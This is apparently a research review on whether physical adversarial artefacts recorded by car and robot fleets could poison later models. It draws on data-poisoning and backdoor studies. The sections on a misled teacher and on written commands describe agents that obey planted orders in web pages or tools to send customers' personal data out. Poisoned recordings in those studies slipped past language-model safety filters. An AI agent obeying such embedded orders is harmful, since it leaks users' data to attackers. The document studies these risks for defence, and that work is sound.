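Fowl and colleagues showed that training on attacked images can ruin a model even when the labels are correct. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as dogs and ships. They altered every training image so that an already trained network would misread it, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and kept the original labels. A new network trained on these images scored 6.25% on ordinary test images, compared with 94.56% after normal training and 10% for random guessing.

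The new network got 99.99% of the altered training images right, but only 6.16% of the original versions. Random noise of the same size did little damage (90.52% accuracy), so the harm came from the attack's particular changes. Fowl and colleagues base their explanation on that of Ilyas and colleagues. To make a trained network classify a dog as a cat, the attack adds faint patterns that normally go with cats. The image is still labeled "dog", so the new network learns that cat patterns mean dog, and it then classifies ordinary cats as dogs.

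They tested this explanation by replacing the true labels with the fooled network's answers, so a dog altered to pass for a cat was labeled "cat". Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

This result doesn't reverse the argument about labels, even though the wrong labels rescued the model, because the network had no unaltered pictures to learn from and was tested on ordinary ones. The fooled network's labels let the cat patterns keep their usual meaning, which is the best outcome available when every training picture is an attack. A fleet's other recordings, by contrast, already teach the model what an ordinary stop sign looks like.

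Adversarial training also uses attacked images with correct labels, but it has the opposite effect because the changes to the images are always new, so the network can't rely on any of them. Fowl and colleagues used fixed changes, which the network could learn as a shortcut. Adversarial training on their poisoned images brought accuracy back to 83.01%.

A captured sticker is fixed too, and in this respect it is more like Fowl and colleagues' poison than like adversarial training. The developer's main protection is the clean data around it. Fowl and colleagues measured how much clean data helps by altering all but a share of the training images and comparing the result with training on the clean share alone. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

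| Clean share of the training set | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, altered images added | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, altered images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Making a tenth of the images clean raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.25% to 85.34%. At that proportion, the altered images helped slightly, because the network had few others. When half or more of the images were clean, including the altered ones lowered accuracy by 0.25 to 1.6 percentage points. This small loss counts as harm under the definition of a persistent poison.

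No roadside artefact will appear in a fifth of a fleet's recordings, so a general collapse like the one from 94.56% to 6.25% is not a realistic risk. But these figures are averages over all classes. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect from recognition. Accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8% because the network had no clean pictures of them. A fleet could see a similar but smaller drop on a rare kind of sign if most of its few recordings of that sign showed the same artefact.

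All of these changes were digital, and the attacker needed a model already trained on clean data to design them. The experiments don't show that a printed object would have the same effect.

### The fooled system supplies the label

The most direct way for a developer to make a temporary error last is to use the fooled model's answer as a training label. In an extreme version of this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image so that a trained classifier put it in another class, then used that class as the image's label. Every label in the new set looked wrong to a person.

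Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on images altered to fool an earlier classifier, each labeled with the wrong class it had been altered to resemble. The new network still classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images far better than chance. It scored 63.3% when the wrong classes were chosen at random and 43.7% when every image of a class was moved to the same wrong class, compared with 95.3% for normal training. Labels from a fooled model match the faint patterns that fooled it, so a new network trained on them learns to rely on the same patterns. The network designs that learned most from this set were also those most easily fooled by attacks made for the original classifier.

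*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports the same result for training on such mislabelled images, but adds that some attacks, which it calls adversarial bugs, don't use these patterns at all. A large sticker may work differently from invisible changes, so physical attacks need their own experiment.

Developers who can't afford to label all their data often deliberately train a model on its own answers. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a small set of examples labelled by people and a large unlabelled set. It guesses a label, called a pseudo-label, for each unlabelled example, then trains on its confident guesses as if a person had made them. One common method accepts a guess when the model gives it a probability of at least 95%.

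*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) attacks this process by adding images without labels. A single strange image often does nothing, because the model infers its correct label from similar images. Carlini instead added a series of images that changed gradually from one the model already labelled correctly to the one he wanted it to mislabel. The model labelled the first images correctly, became confident in that label, and extended it from each image to the next until it had mislabelled the target itself.

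When the added images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts, averaged over three methods and three sets of images. At 0.5%, it succeeded in 91%. Each combination had only eight attempts, so the figures for individual combinations are rough.

More human labels often helped. On CIFAR-10, attacks on one method succeeded five times in eight with 40 human labels, but only one time in eight with 4,000. But attacks on FixMatch, the most accurate method, succeeded seven times in eight regardless of the number of labels. Carlini found that more accurate methods were more vulnerable, and he thinks this is because they extract more from the unlabelled data.

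One variant of the attack is particularly close to the situation of a fleet that keeps updating the same model. The developer starts from an already trained model, which the attacker also has. The attacker alters the target image slightly until that model gives the wrong answer, then starts the series of poisoned images from the altered copy, so an evasion attack on the current model supplies the first poisoned example for the next one. Carlini found this more effective than the original attack because the wrong label had a shorter distance to spread.

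A car's video also changes gradually from frame to frame, so a label could spread along it in the same way. A wrong reading of a marked sign could spread from a distant frame to a close one, or the right reading could spread from the close frame back to the distant one. Which happens depends on where the labelling model is most confident. Carlini's images were blends of two pictures, so his results don't establish what happens in video.

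His attack targeted single images. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) extends the idea to backdoors and similarly concludes that semi-supervised learning is vulnerable to attacks that influence the pseudo-label, which replaces the label a person would have given.

### A misled teacher and its student

The fullest test of the whole chain was done on software agents, programs built on language models that use websites and other tools to do office work. Developers often train a small student model on the output of a larger teacher, as Waymo does with its driving models. For software agents, that output is recordings of the teacher carrying out tasks. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls only something the teacher comes across while working, such as a web page, and never touches the recordings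 directly. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

In one experiment, the teacher handled customer requests for a simulated shop. A tool that seemed to record compliance information returned a hidden order to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. About 200 of the 4,000 recorded examples (5%) contained the leak. In a second experiment, the order was in the code of web pages, where a human visitor wouldn't notice it, and 2.3% of about 54,000 examples were poisoned. Poisoned web examples got through two rounds of checking by other language models, one that worked out the goal of each recording and one that judged its quality.

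| Task | Student obeyed the order before training | Student obeyed the order after training | Normal tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tools | 17% | 100% | 23% and 44% |
| Web browsing | 41% | 92% | 0.6% and 16% |

The student already obeyed such orders occasionally, and training on the teacher's mistakes made it obey them almost every time. Its performance on normal tasks also improved, so the developer would have had good reason to be pleased with the new model.

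The students in the middle columns differ by all of their training, including the good examples, and Boisvert and colleagues don't report how often a student trained only on clean recordings would obey the same order. So the table doesn't strictly meet the test for a persistent poison, but learning to run a shop is very unlikely to explain an increase from 17% to 100%.

They also tried further training with a reward for completing the task, starting from a model whose training data they had poisoned directly. After three rounds, the model completed about 45% of its normal tasks, up from 35%, but it still leaked data in 99.6% of tests with the trigger. The training tasks didn't contain the trigger, so nothing corrected the leak. Even if they had, a reward for finishing the task wouldn't penalise leaking data on the way. Robot developers who label an attempt only by its outcome will also miss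 harm done along the way.

Language-model agents read text, and a written order is a much clearer cue than a sticker seen from a moving car, so the result applies most directly to vehicles and robots whose models can read signs. For other systems, it shows only that errors can pass from a deployed model to its successor even when the attacker has no access to the stored data.

### The label is right but the artefact gives it away

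Training on correctly labelled examples of an attack can still harm the model if the artefact nearly always appears with the same answer. The billboards in *Bait and Switch* worked this way.

A sticker in a correctly labelled image usually isn't enough to plant a backdoor, though. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that methods that work with wrong labels fail with correct ones, because only a wrong label forces the network to use the trigger. The push of 0.01 in the first table is consistent with this. If the sign is easy to read, the model already has the right answer and gains almost nothing from the marking.

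This protection is weaker when the rest of the picture doesn't make the right answer clear. In the car-racing game used by Kalra and colleagues, it is often unclear from a single image whether the car should accelerate. The coloured square therefore gave the model useful information, which is probably why so few poisoned images were enough. A square of fixed random noise worked less well, making the model accelerate 80% of the time.

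The average game score held up until 70% to 80% of the acceleration images contained the square, then fell sharply, and collapsed when all of them did. At 100%, the model had no examples of accelerating without the square, much as the face-recognition model had no clean pictures of the protected people.

A network can learn a false association from very few training examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a handful of correctly labelled images in three data sets, each of 50,000 or 60,000 small pictures. One to three such images were enough for the networks to link the pattern to the class, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. They mention an earlier case from face recognition, in which one training photograph of Tony Blair in front of a pink background made a classifier more likely to label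 any picture with a pink background as Blair.

However, their measure counts every test image for which adding the pattern raises the probability of the class by more than one divided by the number of classes, or 10 percentage points for ten classes. A rise of that size often doesn't change the model's answer. Patterns spread over the whole picture also scored higher than small ones in a corner, and a sticker on a distant sign is more like the small patterns.

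An attacker who can edit the training images depends less on chance. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a backdoor attack that kept the labels correct, needed to poison only 0.05% of the training set, and also worked when the trigger was a physical object. But the poisoned images were carefully designed, and someone who leaves an object beside a road doesn't have that much control over the images.

### Drivers react to the artefact

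A model trained to copy drivers who braked for a projected pedestrian will learn to brake for flat images of this kind. An annotator would find no mistake to correct, because the drivers did brake and braking was sensible.

This route is easier for an attacker than the billboards, which had to stay matched to the traffic lights. An artefact that makes people brake is automatically matched with braking in the data. It could be a projected figure, an odd object in the lane, or a marking that looks like road damage, and the person who put it there needn't know anything about training.

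The upload rule can make the match look stronger than it was. Suppose 100 drivers pass the projection, and 70 brake hard while 30 drive on. If the fleet uploads every hard-braking clip but only one in ten of the others, the data store receives 70 clips with braking and 3 without. Braking then appears in 96% of the training clips, although only 70% of the drivers braked.

Whether this harms the model depends on what it learned to brake for. If the projection is hard to tell from a person, braking may be appropriate caution. The harm is clearer if the model learns to brake for an accidental detail, such as a coloured patch of light at the edge of the projection, and later brakes on a fast road when a similar patch appears without a figure.

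Drivers can also repair the damage. If the car brakes for the projection and the driver presses the accelerator to override it, the clip contains the right response to the artefact. Training on that clip is closer to adversarial training, because the driver has supplied the correct label. The clip is harmful if nobody intervenes and the fleet treats the car's braking as a good example, because the label then comes from the fooled system again.

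None of the studies described here tests a model trained on honest reactions to a physical artefact. The closest evidence comes from Kalra and colleagues, but their demonstrator never saw the coloured square.

### Four hundred frames in ten million

A real fleet would capture few frames of an attack. Suppose a training set has 10 million frames, and 400 of them show the same artefact on a stop sign. The label source labelled 40 of these correctly and the other 360 as "speed limit".

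The mislabelled frames are 0.0036% of the whole set, far too few to show in overall accuracy. But among the frames with the artefact, 90% have the wrong label. If these frames look alike to the model, the share of wrong labels $w$ decides what it learns from them. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to "speed limit" when the artefact is in view. Its average loss on these frames is

$$-\,w \ln q\ -\ (1-w)\ln(1-q)$$

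and this is smallest when $q = w$. At 90%, the model would give "speed limit" a probability of 0.9 and answer "speed limit" every time.

To reverse the majority, the developer has to correct enough labels to make $w$ less than half. Each corrected frame removes one wrong label and adds one right label, so after $c$ corrections

$$w = \frac{360 - c}{400}$$

| Labels corrected | Wrong labels left | Share wrong among frames with the artefact |
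|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 90% |
| 160 | 200 | 50% |
| 161 | 199 | 49.75% |
| 340 | 20 | 5% |
| 360 | 0 | 0% |

Making 161 corrections would barely reverse the majority, leaving the probability of "speed limit" close to 50%. Lowering it to 5% takes 340 corrections. The developer could instead delete wrong frames or add new, correctly labelled ones, but reversing the majority would take 321 of either, about twice as many. Deleting all 400 frames would remove the harm, but the next model could not learn from the artefact and would probably be about as easy to fool as the last.

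This calculation assumes that the network learns the artefact as a separate cue, which it may not do, because the artefact appears on a stop sign and the training set contains thousands of other stop signs with the right label. If a network that ignores the artefact gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 and "speed limit" 0.01, its total loss on the 400 frames is about 1,658, compared with about 130 for a network that has learned the cue with $q = 0.9$. Learning the cue therefore lowers the average loss over 10 million frames by only 0.00015.

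Training programs commonly include a small penalty on large parameters, which may outweigh such a gain. Yang and colleagues found that this kind of penalty weakened the rare cues their networks had learned, as did adding random noise to the images. The network also rarely sees the artefact. If it trains on batches of 1,000 frames, only about one batch in 25 contains it.

The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether a model would learn a cue this rare. Yang and colleagues used one to three images in 50,000 or 60,000, or 0.002% to 0.006% of the data, a range that includes the example's 0.0036%. But their patterns were the same in every picture, while a sticker on a road changes in size, angle and light. Boisvert and colleagues found a sharp threshold when they poisoned the shop data directly. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned examples out of about 4,000, worked 1% of the time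 with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. If the number of poisoned examples matters, 360 frames would be well over that threshold, but if their share of the data matters, 0.0036% is about 700 times too small.

Steps after labelling can also change the share of wrongly labelled frames. If a tool for making synthetic scenes produces 50 versions of each captured frame and these replace the originals, the 360 wrongly labelled frames become 18,000, or 0.18% of the set. Of the frames with the artefact, 90% are still wrongly labelled, but reversing that majority now takes 8,001 corrections instead of 161, unless the developer corrects the labels before making the copies. Making varied copies doesn't necessarily remove the poison. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, report that the effect of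 poisoned three-dimensional shapes, of the sort a lidar records, carried over into synthetic shapes generated from them.

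## Which known physical attacks could become persistent poisons?

The 360 mislabelled frames in the example above passed the upload rule and kept their wrong labels. Most recordings of an artefact would be dropped or correctly labelled before training. The stage at which this happens depends on whether the artefact is a sticker, a projected figure or an object on a workbench.

### Five conditions

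Captured scenes can harm a released model only if all of these hold:

- A vehicle or robot records the artefact, and the recording reaches the developer.
- The recording gets a wrong label, or it gets a right one but the artefact appears with one answer so regularly that the model can use it as a shortcut.
- The recording survives selection, when engineers and their software choose what to train on.
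- The artefact recurs often enough, and looks similar enough each time, for the model to learn it.
- The learned error stays out of the developer's tests. An error that appears in ordinary driving will probably hold up the release, but one that appears only with the artefact probably won't.

A rough count of the harmful examples is

$$H = V\,u\,h\,s$$

where $V$ is the number of times the fleet's machines pass the artefact, $u$ is the chance that a pass leads to an upload, $h$ is the chance that an uploaded recording gets a harmful label, and $s$ is the chance that selection keeps it. With 5,000 passes, a 1% chance of upload, a 10% chance of a harmful label and a 50% chance of selection, $H$ is 2.5, in a training set that may hold millions of examples.

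The formula is too simple because the event that triggers an upload often also helps to label the recording. Suppose that in 250 of the 5,000 passes the car fails to slow for a stickered stop sign and the driver brakes, and that the upload rule sends half of those clips. In the other 4,750 passes nothing unusual happens, and cars send one clip in 10,000. The developer then receives 125 clips in which a driver corrected the car and, on average, less than one in which nobody did. An upload rule that looks for disagreement between driver and car therefore collects mostly clips that contain evidence of the car's mistake. But if an automatic labeller ignores what the driver did, all 125 clips could get the wrong label.

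Robots that send the developer a recording of every attempt don't have this safeguard, because the recordings include subtle mistakes as well as obvious failures.

### Does a hidden object leave anything to upload?

Appearing attacks would probably reach training data much more often than hiding attacks. Developers look for events like a car braking hard for a projected pedestrian, but a car that never detects a stop sign has no detection to report.

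A Tesla patent, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), gives the idea some support. It describes small on-board classifiers that choose scenes for upload. Engineers can train one on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of a scene, such as a tunnel exit, and send it to cars over the air. A high classifier score doesn't always trigger an upload, because the decision can also depend on factors such as the car's location or whether an autonomous driving feature was recently disengaged.

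Phantoms have an advantage under such a rule, because drivers often take over when a car brakes for nothing. The classifier also depends on the network that the artefact fools. If a sticker erases the traces of a stop sign from the network's inner layers, a classifier that uses those layers to detect stop signs may give the scene a low score too. This is an inference from the design, and Karpathy did not measure it.

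Some upload rules also rank events. In the patent *US 12,394,262 B2* (2025), each data-collection condition has a priority, and if the priority is high enough, the driverless vehicle stops to process the data before sending it. A phantom that caused an emergency stop would presumably get a high priority, but a sign that nobody noticed would not be ranked.

But Tesla has also looked for silent mistakes. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that its engineers found more than 200 conditions that pointed to a detection problem, including disagreement between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. They also ran a new network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it controlled nothing, and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. For example, the new network's output would disagree with the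 driver's behaviour if the driver stopped at a sign that the network had missed.

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, recounts that Tesla's engineers noticed detection boxes flickering around half-hidden stop signs. They requested similar images from the fleet and got tens of thousands. Many stickers would also make detections flicker. One that Wang and colleagues studied did this, working at a distance but mostly failing close up.

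The hypothesis is most convincing for an object that every sensor misses throughout the approach. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) 3D-printed a traffic cone with a slightly altered shape to hide it from both sensors. Lidar on a real vehicle missed it in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene both sensors missed it at 85% to 90% of the tested positions. When both miss it, a rule that looks for disagreement between them finds nothing. In a simulator, though, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the cone in all 100 runs, and any developer would want to review a collision. A miss leaves no trace when it has no consequences, such as when a driverless car runs a hidden stop sign at an empty junction.

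Even a missed sign can enter the training data if the car uploads the clip for another reason, such as a nearby cyclist. Object detector training treats any part of an image without a box as background. If the offline model that labels the clip also misses the sign, the sign gets no box and is in effect labeled as background.

The asymmetry therefore exists but is probably weaker than it first looks, at least in a fleet that can compare sensors, networks and drivers in many ways. A hidden object that never reaches the data store can't poison the next model, but that model also can't learn to detect it.

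### Stickers that hide or alter a sign

Carmakers want images of unusual stop signs, so images of stickered ones should reach the developer fairly often. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company, summarised a talk in which Karpathy went through dozens of unusual stop signs, including some that were covered, mounted in unusual ways or active only some of the time.

Human labelers, most drivers, and an offline model that can see the sign up close will probably all provide the correct label, which makes the stickered sign a useful training example of a hard sign. The closest evidence is that Tesla's accuracy improved after its engineers trained on the half-hidden signs, although those signs weren't covered with a design meant to fool the network.

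The result could be different if the deployed model, or a close relative of it, supplies the label. An altered sign could then get the wrong label, but Patel and colleagues point out that a person auditing a training set would easily find mislabelled examples, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" does stand out. A hidden sign would get no box or label, so an auditor who checks only the labelled signs would miss it.

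A sticker can become a trigger if the training images that contain it have the wrong label. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes an earlier model that learned to respond to a yellow square added digitally to its training images, and then misread a stop sign with a real yellow post-it note on it. The note was close enough to the digital square to work, so copies of a street sticker needn't match perfectly either. But those researchers chose the wrong labels themselves.

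Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that a car's headlights activate at night and that have little effect by day. Daytime clips of the same sign would show the correct label, provided the developer can match them to the night clips. Karpathy lists location and time of day among the details a car may send with its images. If a developer removes the location to protect drivers' privacy, it loses this way of checking the label.

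If the wrong label gets through, the error will appear only when the sticker does, so an ordinary road test won't find it. But captured stickers are more likely to improve the model than harm it, as long as the model's own readings aren't used as its training labels.

A model that adapts while in use has no labels except its own predictions. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) tested image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to whatever they process. A small share of poisoned images made the models significantly worse, even though the attacker couldn't choose when those images arrived. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) measured the damage by the errors on other users' unaltered images, so in a vehicle this kind of harm would show up on ordinary roads. Recurrence would then be the only one of the five conditions that an artefact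 still had to meet to poison the model. Both papers studied classifiers, not vehicles.

### False signs and billboards

Wang and colleagues list a 2024 appearing attack that its inventors tested on one Tesla model. A false sign has to fool a car with sign memory for only a moment, but this is less of an advantage once a clip reaches the developer, because an offline model that uses the whole clip will tend to discard a sign it detects in only a few frames.

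People will leave a poster unlabelled if its pattern fools a network but doesn't look like a sign to them, so the next model will learn to ignore it. A realistic picture of a stop sign in an advertisement is harder to label, because the answer depends on what the developer asks. People would probably answer yes to "Is this a stop sign?" but no to "Does the car have to stop?", and drivers also answer the second question when they pass the picture without stopping. Tesla apparently met this problem without any attacker, since Roboflow's summary also includes signs that do not require stopping.

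If many training examples show signs on large flat panels, all correctly labeled as not applying to the car, the model might learn to discount any sign on an unusual background, including a real one that a road worker holds up. Testers would have a fair chance of noticing this error because it would appear in ordinary driving. On balance, correctly labeled false signs are more likely to improve the model than to harm it, but this conclusion rests on reasoning alone.

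The animal pictures that Patel and colleagues showed on billboards beside traffic lights are a separate case, because they never fooled a car before the retraining. The experiment tested whether the network would learn the pattern, but not whether the scenes would pass an upload rule or be selected for training. The verdict "shown in an experiment" therefore covers only the learning.

### Altered lane markings

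A road patch that bends the detected lane makes the car drift. A driver who grabs the wheel to correct it creates the kind of disagreement between driver and software that can trigger a data upload. An annotator would probably draw the lane correctly, because the dirty-looking patch that Sato and colleagues designed leaves the real lines visible.

Software may instead label the data using later parts of the recording. CleanTechnica's *New Tesla Patent Reveals Tesla's Vision For Making Its Cars More Intiutive* (2021) describes a patent filing in which Tesla builds training data from sequences of images over time. For lanes, the car's position a few seconds later could show where the lane ran. That is a good label if a person was steering, but if the lane-keeping system was steering and nobody corrected it, the label includes any mistake the system made. Drivers will correct large drifts, so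 mainly small ones would enter the training data this way.

Experiments with traffic cones showed that lane detectors can learn a false bend from very little data, but the attackers in those experiments had redrawn the lane lines. Liao and colleagues' road photographs included two kinds of cones that differed in shape and colour, which suggests that the object doesn't have to look identical each time to trigger the learned behaviour.

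Correctly labelled data could also do harm. Tencent Keen Security Lab guessed that Tesla's network had trained on many damaged lane lines, which may be why it accepted a few stickers as a line. Correctly labelled recordings of hidden lane lines could make the next model even more likely to accept false ones. Whether these recordings count as a persistent poison would depend on the test set $T$, because they would help on tests with hidden lines and hurt on tests with false ones.

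Cracks, tar seams and repairs are common, so a model that had learned to follow them would drift on ordinary roads too. That makes the error easier to find. The fleet also has many ordinary recordings of road repairs to offset the captured ones. The verdict on lane markings is plausible but untested, based on reasoning and the laboratory's guess.

### Projected phantoms

Of all the artefacts, a projected pedestrian is probably the most likely to appear in the data a car sends to the developer, because it can cause hard braking and a disagreement between sensors at the same moment. Its effect also depends the most on where the labels come from.

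| Label source | Likely label for a projected pedestrian | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| A person who sees one frame | "Pedestrian" | Reinforces the mistake |
| A person who watches the clip | Often "projection" or nothing | Helps |
| An offline model with camera images only | Depends on whether it is fooled as well | Uncertain |
| Radar or lidar | Nothing there | Helps |
| The deployed model | "Pedestrian" | Reinforces the mistake |
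| Drivers who brake | Brake | May teach braking for flat images |
| Drivers who carry on | Keep driving | Helps, but may weaken caution towards real people |

The projection in the last row could cause harm even though its label, "nothing there", is true. A convincing projection of a person can look much like a poorly lit person to a camera, so a model that learns to ignore such projections may become slower to react to poorly lit people. A projection that vanishes during a recording could also mislead a model that predicts video, much as the planted delivery rider did in *BadDreamer*.

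Projections are unlikely to recur often because they need darkness and a running projector. Printed versions could last longer. Gupta and Passerone describe posters that blend into the road surface and make detectors report objects that aren't there. But a person labeling a clip of such a poster would see only road, so the labels would teach the model to ignore it.

Fleets also often encounter harmless phantoms. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, which counted 221 conditions for finding training data on Tesla's fleet, jokingly suggested a 222nd for inactive traffic lights on the back of a moving truck. Streets also have plenty of printed images of people, on buses and shop fronts. A model that had learned to brake for flat figures would probably brake for some of these too, and testers could notice. Phantoms are plausible but untested as a poison, and the risk is much lower for a fleet that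 checks its camera labels against lidar or radar.

### False lidar returns, and lidar as the labeller

False echoes can make lidar software detect a vehicle that isn't there. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) cites an attack on Apollo 2.5 that succeeded about 75% of the time. If people label the scene from the camera image, they will see an empty road, and the next model can learn to distrust such echoes. This training can also help models that combine both sensors. *CALICO* (2023) found, in agreement with earlier work, that lidar tends to dominate in these models after standard training, so a camera image of an empty road doesn't necessarily prevent the false detection.

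An attack on lidar would probably matter more where lidar supplies the labels for camera models. Some developers train this way. *SABER* (2025) notes that several existing detectors use lidar data in training but run on cameras alone. According to Dynamically Typed, Tesla used radar in a similar way, alongside people and large networks, to label its fleet's images. In such a system, a false echo would put the label "vehicle ahead" on a picture of an empty road. Because the model being trained predicts an empty road with high confidence, each such example causes a large update in the wrong direction.

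But the picture usually contains nothing that the model could tie to the wrong label, unless the laser also shows up in the camera image. Suppose 100 pictures are labelled with a false vehicle and a million similar pictures of empty road are labelled correctly. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the calculation that gave $q = w$ for the stickered sign applies here too, and the model gives a false vehicle a probability of about 0.01%. The model might instead recognise the junction from its background, and the error would then stay there.

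Objects that lidar misses are more worrying than false returns. Cao and colleagues' cone has a visible shape, so if a lidar labeller misses it, the camera image shows a slightly odd cone with no box around it. The training data then pairs a wrong label with a visual cue. Guo and colleagues' depth models learned from this combination, but it was in 10% of their training images, and a roadside object is unlikely to reach that share. So the asymmetry probably holds, but more for objects that escape lidar than for false returns, and nobody seems to have tested either in a training pipeline.

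Lidar labels can correct what a camera attack would teach, but only if the artefact is in the training data. *SABER* tested GeoBEV, a camera-only detector trained with lidar supervision, on scenes with specially designed objects. Its mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.16 in one version of the test and to 0.23 in another.

Lazrag and colleagues studied a more direct attack on lidar data, in which the attacker adds corrupted but correctly labeled 3D shapes to a public data set, at rates of up to 40%. Someone who aims a laser at passing cars can't approach that rate, because the equipment has to target cars one at a time. False lidar returns are therefore unlikely to poison a fleet. The verdict changes to "plausible but untested" only where lidar is used to label the camera data and the same false return affects many cars.

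### Tape on a sensor

Only the taped car's own recordings show the tape, and an upload rule can keep their number small. Karpathy's patent gives the example of collecting data from a car at most once every 30 minutes. At that rate, a car that drives an hour a day would send two or three clips a day. A stickered sign that 300 different fleet cars pass each day could appear in up to 300 clips a day.

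The label would usually be right as well. A person can tell that tape covers part of the picture, and an offline model can infer the label from the other cameras. The tape also stays on the lens whatever the car does, so it isn't tied to any one label. A few such clips would probably help the next model cope with dirty lenses.

The exception is a small fleet in which each machine has its own job. Suppose one robot out of 16 has a mark on its lens and is the only one that makes tea. About 6% of the data would show the mark, always with tea-making, and every label would be right. If someone later marked the lens of a robot that restocks groceries, the model might take the mark as evidence that the task is making tea. The spoken or written instruction should usually prevent this, because it names the task. For cars, tape is an unlikely poison wherever the labels come from. This is reasoning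 rather than a test result, and it would be easy to check.

### Patterns that corrupt distance

An ordinary striped fence can mislead two-camera software. Scenes that mislead it can therefore fill a fleet's data store without an attacker, because a car that brakes for a fence will upload some of them.

An offline model's usual advantage is its size, which doesn't help much here. If it estimates distance by matching the same two images as the car, the match is just as ambiguous. Some depth models train without labels. The training program uses the estimated distances to shift one camera's image onto the other's, and the loss measures how badly they fit. When the stripes repeat exactly, a match that is one stripe off fits just as well as the right one, so the loss doesn't penalize the error.

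Even then, the captured scenes may not count as a persistent poison, because a model trained without them would probably misjudge the fence too. They would add harm only if training on them spread the mistake, for instance to other striped surfaces.

Lidar doesn't depend on matching two images, so its distances are right. An offline program can also work out the distance to a fence from how fast it grows in the image as the camera moves towards it for, say, two seconds. If the labels come from either of these sources, misleading patterns are more likely to improve the model. If they come from two-camera matching, the patterns could plausibly harm it. The error would show in ordinary driving because fences and shutters are common, and comparing the car's estimates with lidar would reveal it.

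### Written commands

A sign with a written command can fool a model that reads text, and a later model trained on data containing that sign learns it unusually easily because it already understands language. In experiments with software agents, Boisvert and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger text, each 100 tokens long and present in 5% of the training examples. Text resembling ordinary web page descriptions worked in 98.2% of tests, and a string of meaningless codes worked in 8.4%.

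For a vehicle, recurrence would be easier to satisfy with written text than with stickers. A sticker has to look roughly the same in each recording, whereas a sentence could appear in a different colour or typeface, or on a different wall, and still be the same cue to a model that reads it.

Selecting which data to train on might not help much either. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety models over their poisoned web recordings. The best caught 69.3% without flagging any harmless ones, leaving 372 of the 1,242 poisoned examples by their count. When they poisoned the web data directly, the backdoor first appeared at 225 examples, and 454 gave a 99.1% success rate. In the shop experiments, at 5% poisoning, the attack succeeded in 47% of tests on the smallest of the four trained models and in over 99% on the three larger ones.

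On the road, the source of the training labels makes a large difference. Drivers will ignore an absurd order on a placard, so a model that copies them learns to ignore it too. An automatic labeller that reads text may be fooled by the same placard as the car's model. A robot's mistake can also enter the training data if the robot obeys the sign but still finishes its task, and an operator marks the attempt as a success.

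Correct labels carry some risk too, because drivers rightly obey some written orders, such as a detour sign or a handwritten "road closed". The model has to learn which texts have authority, and recordings of drivers don't always show this. If a fake roadworks sign also fools the drivers, their behaviour becomes the label, and the model can learn to obey the sign too.

A model that had learned to obey roadside text in general would show it in ordinary traffic, where shop signs and advertisements are full of commands, but a model that had learned to obey only one phrase would not. Experiments on software agents support the idea that this kind of attack could become a persistent poison. It is plausible for vehicles and robots too, but untested.

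### Everyday objects near a robot's workspace

Robots meet the upload condition more easily than cars because developers often keep recordings of whole attempts. A workbench also changes less than a street, so an object can more easily look the same each time. Getting a wrong label is harder. If an operator demonstrates the task correctly while a mug is on the bench, the data contains the right movements and the model learns nothing from the mug.

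The experiments, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues on two industrial arms, therefore depend on someone supplying wrong movements. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot works, shows a real robot told to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant is in view, the robot instead picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the workspace. This example doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that the trigger can be an ordinary object.

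Huang and colleagues made the poisoned demonstrations in their simulated tests by having the robot carry out the wrong task, not by editing images. They kept the successful runs and replayed the recorded movements to check them. In one test, five such runs replaced five of the 500 original demonstrations, each from a different task. A dishonest operator could record such demonstrations by hand, but could not control the training as Huang and colleagues did.

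*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists many more backdoors that researchers have planted in robot policies through poisoned data. Most of the tests used simulators, and a few used real arms such as the UR3e. The survey classes these attackers as having access to the data but not the training code.

Selection could miss some poisoned demonstrations. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a dishonest supplier whose recorded demonstrations look safe and would produce a safe robot if the developer trained on them directly. The harmful behaviour appears only when the developer trains a world model on the recordings and uses it to generate synthetic training data, so a check on the original recordings would find nothing. However, the supplier has to alter the video frames, so an object on a bench can't do this by itself.

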